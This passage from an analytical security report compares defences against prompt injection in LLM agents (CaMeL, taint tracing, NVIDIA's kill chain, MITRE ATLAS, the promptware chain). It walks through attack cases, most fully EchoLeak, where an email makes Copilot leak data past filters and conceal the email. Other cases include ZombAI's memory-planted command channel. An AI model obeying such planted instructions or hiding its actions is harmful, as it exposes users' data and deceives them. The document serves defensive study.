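Malicious text in the email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged LLM wrote the program without seeing the email. The text can still make the quarantined LLM return the attacker's address, so the labels and policies are necessary. Willison's 2023 proposal for the two-LLM design didn't include labels or policies, a gap the CaMeL researchers pointed out.

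Ma and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks against CaMeL on five models. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Model | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: CaMeL | Tasks: no defence | Tasks: CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7 | 1.8 | 77.2 | 52.6 |
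| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7 | 0.3 | 63.2 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5 | 0.5 | 89.5 | 38.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 70.2 | 40.4 |

The protection worked very well, but the share of tasks the agents completed fell by between 25 and 50 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted nearly all of these attacks, so for that model the added protection doesn't seem worth the loss unless a single successful attack would do very serious harm.

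*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a much smaller loss, summarising the original results as showing that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on the same benchmark with "comparable task performance". Some of the difference may come from the choice of models, since Ma and colleagues used mostly small ones and the privileged LLM has to write correct code. Tool documentation also matters, because the privileged LLM writes its program before any tool returns a result, so it needs the format of the results in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that the benchmark's standard tool descriptions leave this out, and that the original CaMeL evaluation had to add it.

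Other drawbacks are harder to remove. Somebody has to write and update the policies, and users who get too many approval requests start to approve everything. The design is poorly suited to a request to do whatever is on a to-do list, because the plan depends on text that the planner isn't allowed to see. A hijacked quarantined LLM can also still return a false summary. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, note that CaMeL checks each policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call, so a long task can fail at its last step. Their extension checks the whole program before it starts.

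Narrowing an agent's tool permissions is a less disruptive compromise. Progent, which limits an agent to the tool calls its task requires, kept the success rate of Ma and colleagues' attacks between 0.5% and 7.7% and reduced task completion by at most about 11 percentage points. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, however, it reduced the GPT-4o-mini agent's completion rate from 47% to 7%. Permissions are easy to narrow only when someone can predict what the agent will need.

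### Taint tracing and the problem of loops

Taint tracing is a simpler version of CaMeL's labels, applied to a whole run. As NVIDIA defines it, the application marks a run that has received untrusted data, then either blocks sensitive tools or requires fresh approval to use them. For example, an agent that has read a stranger's web page would need fresh approval before sending an email.

How well taint tracing works depends on the autonomy level. At levels 1 and 2, the developer can find in advance where untrusted data would reach a sensitive tool, and can often reorder the steps or isolate the data. At level 3, text from a web page can influence the next search, then the plan, and then the next tool call, so the taint can reach any later component. NVIDIA calls taint tracing at this level "almost intractable" in the general case.

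NVIDIA nevertheless recommends taint tracing for level 3, which makes sense if the application only marks a run as tainted while it is happening. A developer can't work out beforehand which actions will stay free of untrusted data. A simple mark is easy to apply but very coarse, because once an agent has read one untrusted page, every later sensitive action needs approval, including the many that have nothing to do with the page. CaMeL can be more precise because its program shows where each value came from. An LLM that mixes everything in one context provides no such record. NVIDIA's last resort is manual approval for every sensitive tool, which brings back the problem of users who approve without reading.

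### NVIDIA's 2026 position: hard limits belong outside the agent

By August 2026, NVIDIA had distinguished between kinds of defence more sharply than in its 2025 post. *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* separates behavioural controls, which influence what an agent tries to do, from infrastructure controls, which determine what it can do. Behavioural controls include prompts, model safeguards and the logic of the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and manages its context and tools. Infrastructure controls include isolation, credentials and network rules. NVIDIA considers both kinds necessary but only infrastructure controls authoritative.

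The post says that the secure environment should exist before the agent starts, because a control isn't effective if the agent can choose not to use it. Access keys should be short-lived and, ideally, out of the agent's reach. Warning signs such as anomaly scores may reduce an agent's access but never extend it. The post promotes OpenShell, NVIDIA's own product for this purpose, but the adaptive-attack results support the general argument for controls that the agent can't avoid.

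This changes the relative importance of the 2025 defences. Narrow tool permissions, controls on writing to shared data, and blocked network requests provide most of the protection. Injection detectors, adversarial training and rephrasing reduce the number of attacks that reach these hard limits, and monitoring can trigger tighter restrictions. Some of the 2025 defences could be either behavioural or infrastructure. A check on tool calls is behavioural if an LLM judges whether the call matches the user's request, but infrastructure if the system that performs the action enforces a fixed policy. CaMeL's policies also count as infrastructure, provided that the agent can't change or bypass the interpreter.

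In the RAG example, the browser's CSP becomes more important than the link filter, and access rules on the database can't help much because the user was entitled to the documents. NVIDIA acknowledges that infrastructure can enforce the wrong policy and that a permitted service can have unintended effects. An agent allowed to email a customer can still send a false statement, and the main defence against that kind of harm is still behavioural controls or a person who checks the message.

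## How the model compares with MITRE ATLAS and other descriptions of the same attacks

Security teams describe attacks on AI systems in three main ways. A chain, such as NVIDIA's, puts the steps of an attack in order and helps a defender decide where to interrupt it. A catalogue lists methods attackers use, so a defender can check which ones would work against a particular system. A classification sorts attacks or risks into types, so people who write policies and test plans can use the same terms.

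NVIDIA said at the start of its 2025 post that it would connect the AI Kill Chain to other security models. The post mentions Lockheed Martin's chain and NVIDIA's own autonomy levels, but not the catalogue or the classifications that security teams are most likely to know.

### MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of techniques

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as persistence, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to ATT&CK tactics, and the other two, AI model access and AI attack staging, are specific to AI.

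ATLAS is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reported that MITRE had moved to monthly releases and expanded its coverage of agents. By August, EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques. MITRE also gives each technique a maturity level, from "feasible" (it has worked in research) through "demonstrated" to "realized". NVIDIA's model has no equivalent to these levels, which help defenders decide what to deal with first.

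ATLAS also covers attacks that don't fit NVIDIA's stages. In one of its case studies, researchers at the company Skyld extracted image-editing models from the Google Photos app. In another, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy the abilities of its model Claude. The attackers in both cases wanted the model itself and didn't need to hijack its output for another user.

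The 16 tactics in ATLAS don't form a required sequence, but MITRE records the order of events within each case study. In one case, an attacker targeted MathGPT, an application that used an LLM to write and run code for maths problems. The attacker first tried some harmless injections, which MITRE files under execution. Initial access comes later in the record, followed by execution again, the theft of a password-like key, and a crash. Defenders can therefore use ATLAS to see the order of a particular attack, but not to predict the order of the next one.

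### NIST and OWASP: classifications of attacks and risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new draft of its attack classification, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft sorts attacks by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life cycle at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes mitigations and includes a glossary.

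NVIDIA's poison stage includes both tainted training data and malicious forum posts. Sorting attacks by life cycle separates the two, which is useful because different teams may be responsible for preventing them.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks risks in its Top 10 lists so that developers know which to address first. The 2025 list for LLM applications puts prompt injection at number one. The ranking is easy to use in a review, but it includes little about how one problem leads to another.

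Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, argues that "taxonomy alone is insufficient". He uses four standard questions for planning a system's security, and places ATLAS under the second, "What can go wrong?" NVIDIA's model addresses both this question and the third, what to do about it, by attaching defences to each stage. ATLAS also includes mitigations.

### The promptware kill chain

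The model most similar to NVIDIA's is the seven-stage chain that Brodt and colleagues published in January 2026. They define promptware as prompts engineered to behave like malware inside an LLM application. They think the term "prompt injection" is now too broad and makes people think of a single flaw that a good enough filter could fix.

The last column of this table counts how many of the 36 incidents and studies in their survey include each stage.

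| Promptware stage | What happens | Closest part of NVIDIA's model | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The malicious prompt enters the LLM's context | Poison and the start of hijack | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The prompt gets the LLM past a restriction, usually by jailbreaking | Hijack | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt uses the LLM to explore the application | No separate stage | 1 |
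| Persistence | The prompt survives beyond one response | Persist | 17 |
| Command and control (C2) | The application keeps fetching new instructions | Iterate/pivot | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, users or applications | Iterate/pivot | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker causes the intended harm | Impact | 36 |

#### Two meanings of reconnaissance

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 21 classes of defence and found none against reconnaissance, while NVIDIA lists four. The counts differ because the two kill chains use "reconnaissance" for different activities, not because the evidence conflicts.

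In NVIDIA's model, a human attacker studies the application first, and the company running it can make this harder, for example by limiting who has access. In the promptware chain, the malicious prompt is already in the context and gets the LLM to find out what files, tools and storage are available. Limiting access to authorised users doesn't help at that point, because the prompt is working through an authorised user's session.

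ATLAS has a separate tactic for each activity, reconnaissance for the first and discovery for the second. "Discovery" would be a clearer name for the promptware stage too.

The lack of defences also results partly from how Brodt and colleagues sorted them. They list restricting an agent to the tools it needs for its current step as a defence against lateral movement, but this should also reduce what a malicious prompt can make the agent discover.

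#### Jailbreaking as a separate stage

Brodt and colleagues define prompt injection as getting text into the LLM's context, and jailbreaking as getting the LLM to do something that its training or instructions would otherwise prevent. NVIDIA's hijack stage covers both the LLM reading the text and its output starting to serve the attacker.

The distinction is useful when a model reads a malicious instruction and refuses it, because the attacker has achieved initial access but not privilege escalation, and can try again with different wording. But many injections ask for something the LLM would do anyway, such as summarising a document or adding a link. Brodt and colleagues accept that initial access may be enough in such cases, so jailbreaking is an optional stage in their chain. NVIDIA's chain requires the hijack stage, at least for prompt injection, because an attack fails if the LLM's output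 never serves the attacker.

#### Separating command and control from lateral movement

The survey gives a good reason to separate lateral movement from command and control (C2), which NVIDIA combines in iterate/pivot. Eleven cases include lateral movement and two include C2 through prompts, but none includes both. The two activities also depend on different features of the application. C2 needs a way to fetch the attacker's new instructions, usually from the internet. Lateral movement needs a shared database, outgoing messages or permission to control other software. Blocking unknown websites could therefore stop C2 without stopping a worm from spreading through a company's internal email.

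The two C2 cases are Reprompt, in which Copilot kept requesting instructions from a server, and ZombAI, from October 2024. In ZombAI, a malicious web page led ChatGPT to save in its memory an instruction to check a GitHub page for new commands in later conversations. In other cases, the attacker used a prompt to run code on a computer and then installed conventional malware with its own C2 channel. Brodt and colleagues don't count those as C2 through prompts, because the LLM plays no further part.

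MITRE has since recorded another example that falls between the two groups. In February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to make the OpenClaw agent run a script. The script added instructions to the agent's future prompts, and an attacker could use those instructions to send the agent new commands.

### What the survey of 36 cases shows

Brodt and colleagues' cases run from February 2023 to January 2026. The number of stages per case rose over that time:

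| Period | Cases | Cases with four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025–January 2026 | 21 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 22 |

The paper's abstract gives the total as "at least twenty-one", but its table of results adds up to 22. No case has more than five stages.

The increase is plausible, since applications gained memory, tools and access to private data during these years, but the evidence for it is limited. The authors chose prominent cases, only three of them from 2023, and coded them with their own scheme. Three of the nine cases with five stages come from earlier research by Nassi, one of the authors. Researchers trying to show how far an attack can go will naturally produce long chains, which may not be typical of criminal attacks.

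Some of the paper's classifications are also generous. In one of Nassi's cases, a calendar invitation led Google Assistant to open Zoom and stream video of the victim. The paper counts opening Zoom as lateral movement and streaming the video as the action on objective. Both would fall under impact in NVIDIA's model.

An attack with more stages isn't necessarily more harmful. The theft from the Freysa agent needed only three stages, while the Morris II worm, which had five, was an experiment.

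### EchoLeak described in three ways

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that bypassed the company's redaction of web addresses. Fortune (2025) reported it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim didn't have to click anything. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May, before the details became public in June.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public information, without reproducing it:

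1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. It read like a request to a human colleague, and Microsoft's injection detector let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. The LLM followed the instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image. Microsoft's filter removed external links written in the usual way, but missed a less common notation.
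4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically. The content security policy (CSP) blocked unknown websites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch other addresses. The request reached the attacker through that service.

The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect anything. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a real-world exploit. Its target was a real product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, and MITRE records it as an exercise, not an incident.

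In the table below, the promptware column follows Brodt and colleagues' coding. The ATLAS column applies MITRE's definitions, including those in its entries *LLM Prompt Crafting* and *Indirect* (indirect prompt injection). This column is not MITRE's own breakdown of the case.

| Event | NVIDIA | Promptware | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker studies Copilot's defences | Recon | Not covered | Reconnaissance (tactic) |
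| The attacker writes and sends the email | Poison | Initial access | LLM Prompt Crafting (technique) |
| The email stays in the mailbox | Persist | Persistence, dependent on retrieval | Persistence (tactic) |
| Copilot combines the email with internal data, and the LLM follows it | Hijack | Initial access and privilege escalation | Indirect prompt injection (technique) |
| The LLM writes the data into an image address | Hijack | Actions on objective | Collection (tactic) |
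| The software requests the image | Impact | Actions on objective | Exfiltration (tactic) |

NVIDIA's model describes the end of the attack most clearly. It separates the LLM writing the data into its answer, when the link filter should have acted, from the data leaving, when the CSP should have. The promptware chain puts both events in one stage. But NVIDIA's model has no stage for getting past defences, and EchoLeak consisted largely of getting past three of them. Brodt and colleagues treat evasion as part of every stage. ATLAS has a defence evasion tactic, but it covers AI-based security software, so it fits the injection detector better than the link filter or the CSP.

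The promptware coding highlights Copilot's mixing of outside email with internal documents, which made the theft possible. But calling this privilege escalation stretches the term, because the application combined the material automatically and nobody had to jailbreak the LLM. Without that stage, EchoLeak would have three stages instead of four and would no longer count toward the total of 22.

ATLAS gives the defender standard names to search for, along with related cases and mitigations, but the defender can't tell from the names alone why the combination worked. The same is true of OWASP's lists. Reddy and Gujral needed five of the ten entries in the 2023 LLM list to cover the steps of EchoLeak. For the Teams service, they also needed OWASP's separate list for web applications, because a trusted server that fetches an attacker's address is an old kind of web flaw. A team that looked only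 for AI-specific problems could easily have missed it.

### The objection to a fixed order

Attackers can skip a chain's stages, repeat them or complete several at once. According to Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain*, an attacker can combine the reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain in a single prompt, file or web page, and exploitation begins as soon as the AI model reads it. Pillar proposes a shorter chain of four steps and matches the agent's individual tool calls to techniques in ATT&CK or ATLAS.

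MITRE's records support the objection. Besides the MathGPT case, ATLAS describes a red team that stole a model and its data, used them to prepare misleading inputs, and then attacked the running system, so exfiltration came near the middle of the attack. One technique can also serve two aims: PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS entries, lists planting malicious prompts through public-facing applications under both initial access and persistence. NVIDIA's poison and persist stages overlap in the same way in the RAG example.

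Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers may skip, merge or reorder stages, and describe their chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". This is a reasonable answer for a team that uses the chain as a checklist. It is less convincing as a defence of Brodt and colleagues' survey, which treats a higher stage count as a sign that attacks have advanced, because loose boundaries between stages make the counts imprecise.

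Attacks were originally modeled as chains because breaking one link stops the attack. A stricter version of the objection is that this works only if the attack needs that link. In the survey, every case includes initial access and actions on objective, but fewer than half include persistence and fewer than a third include lateral movement. Blocking those last two stages limits the damage from some attacks and does nothing against others. In NVIDIA's model, a harmful prompt injection has to pass through poison, hijack and impact, even if two of them happen almost simultaneously, but it doesn't need the persist stage or the loop. A defender who wants to stop an attack completely should therefore concentrate on the three necessary stages, whatever order the others come in.

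### Other "AI kill chains" and the uptake of NVIDIA's version

Several people have used the term "AI kill chain" for different things. Lynch and Harang presented their three-link "AI Kill Chain" in August 2025. That same month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used the phrase in the title of a post about how prompt injection led Devin, an AI coding agent, to expose its machine's network ports to the internet. Pillar's four-step chain is another version. Faizan's *An AI Kill Chain Simulation*, published by the security company Forcepoint, uses the term for a simulated attack on a company's AI infrastructure. Someone who says that a product or test "covers the AI kill chain" may therefore not mean NVIDIA's five stages.

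Public evidence that other organisations have adopted or tested NVIDIA's version is hard to find. An anonymous reference site for red teams has an entry called *NVIDIA AI Kill Chain*, which recommends the model for planning realistic tests and for explaining them to managers who already know Lockheed Martin's chain. The entry suggests interest in the model, but doesn't show that any team has used it or found more weaknesses with it. Brodt and colleagues, whose work is the closest to NVIDIA's, cite the paper on the company's NeMo Guardrails software among their 105 references, but not the AI Kill Chain post.
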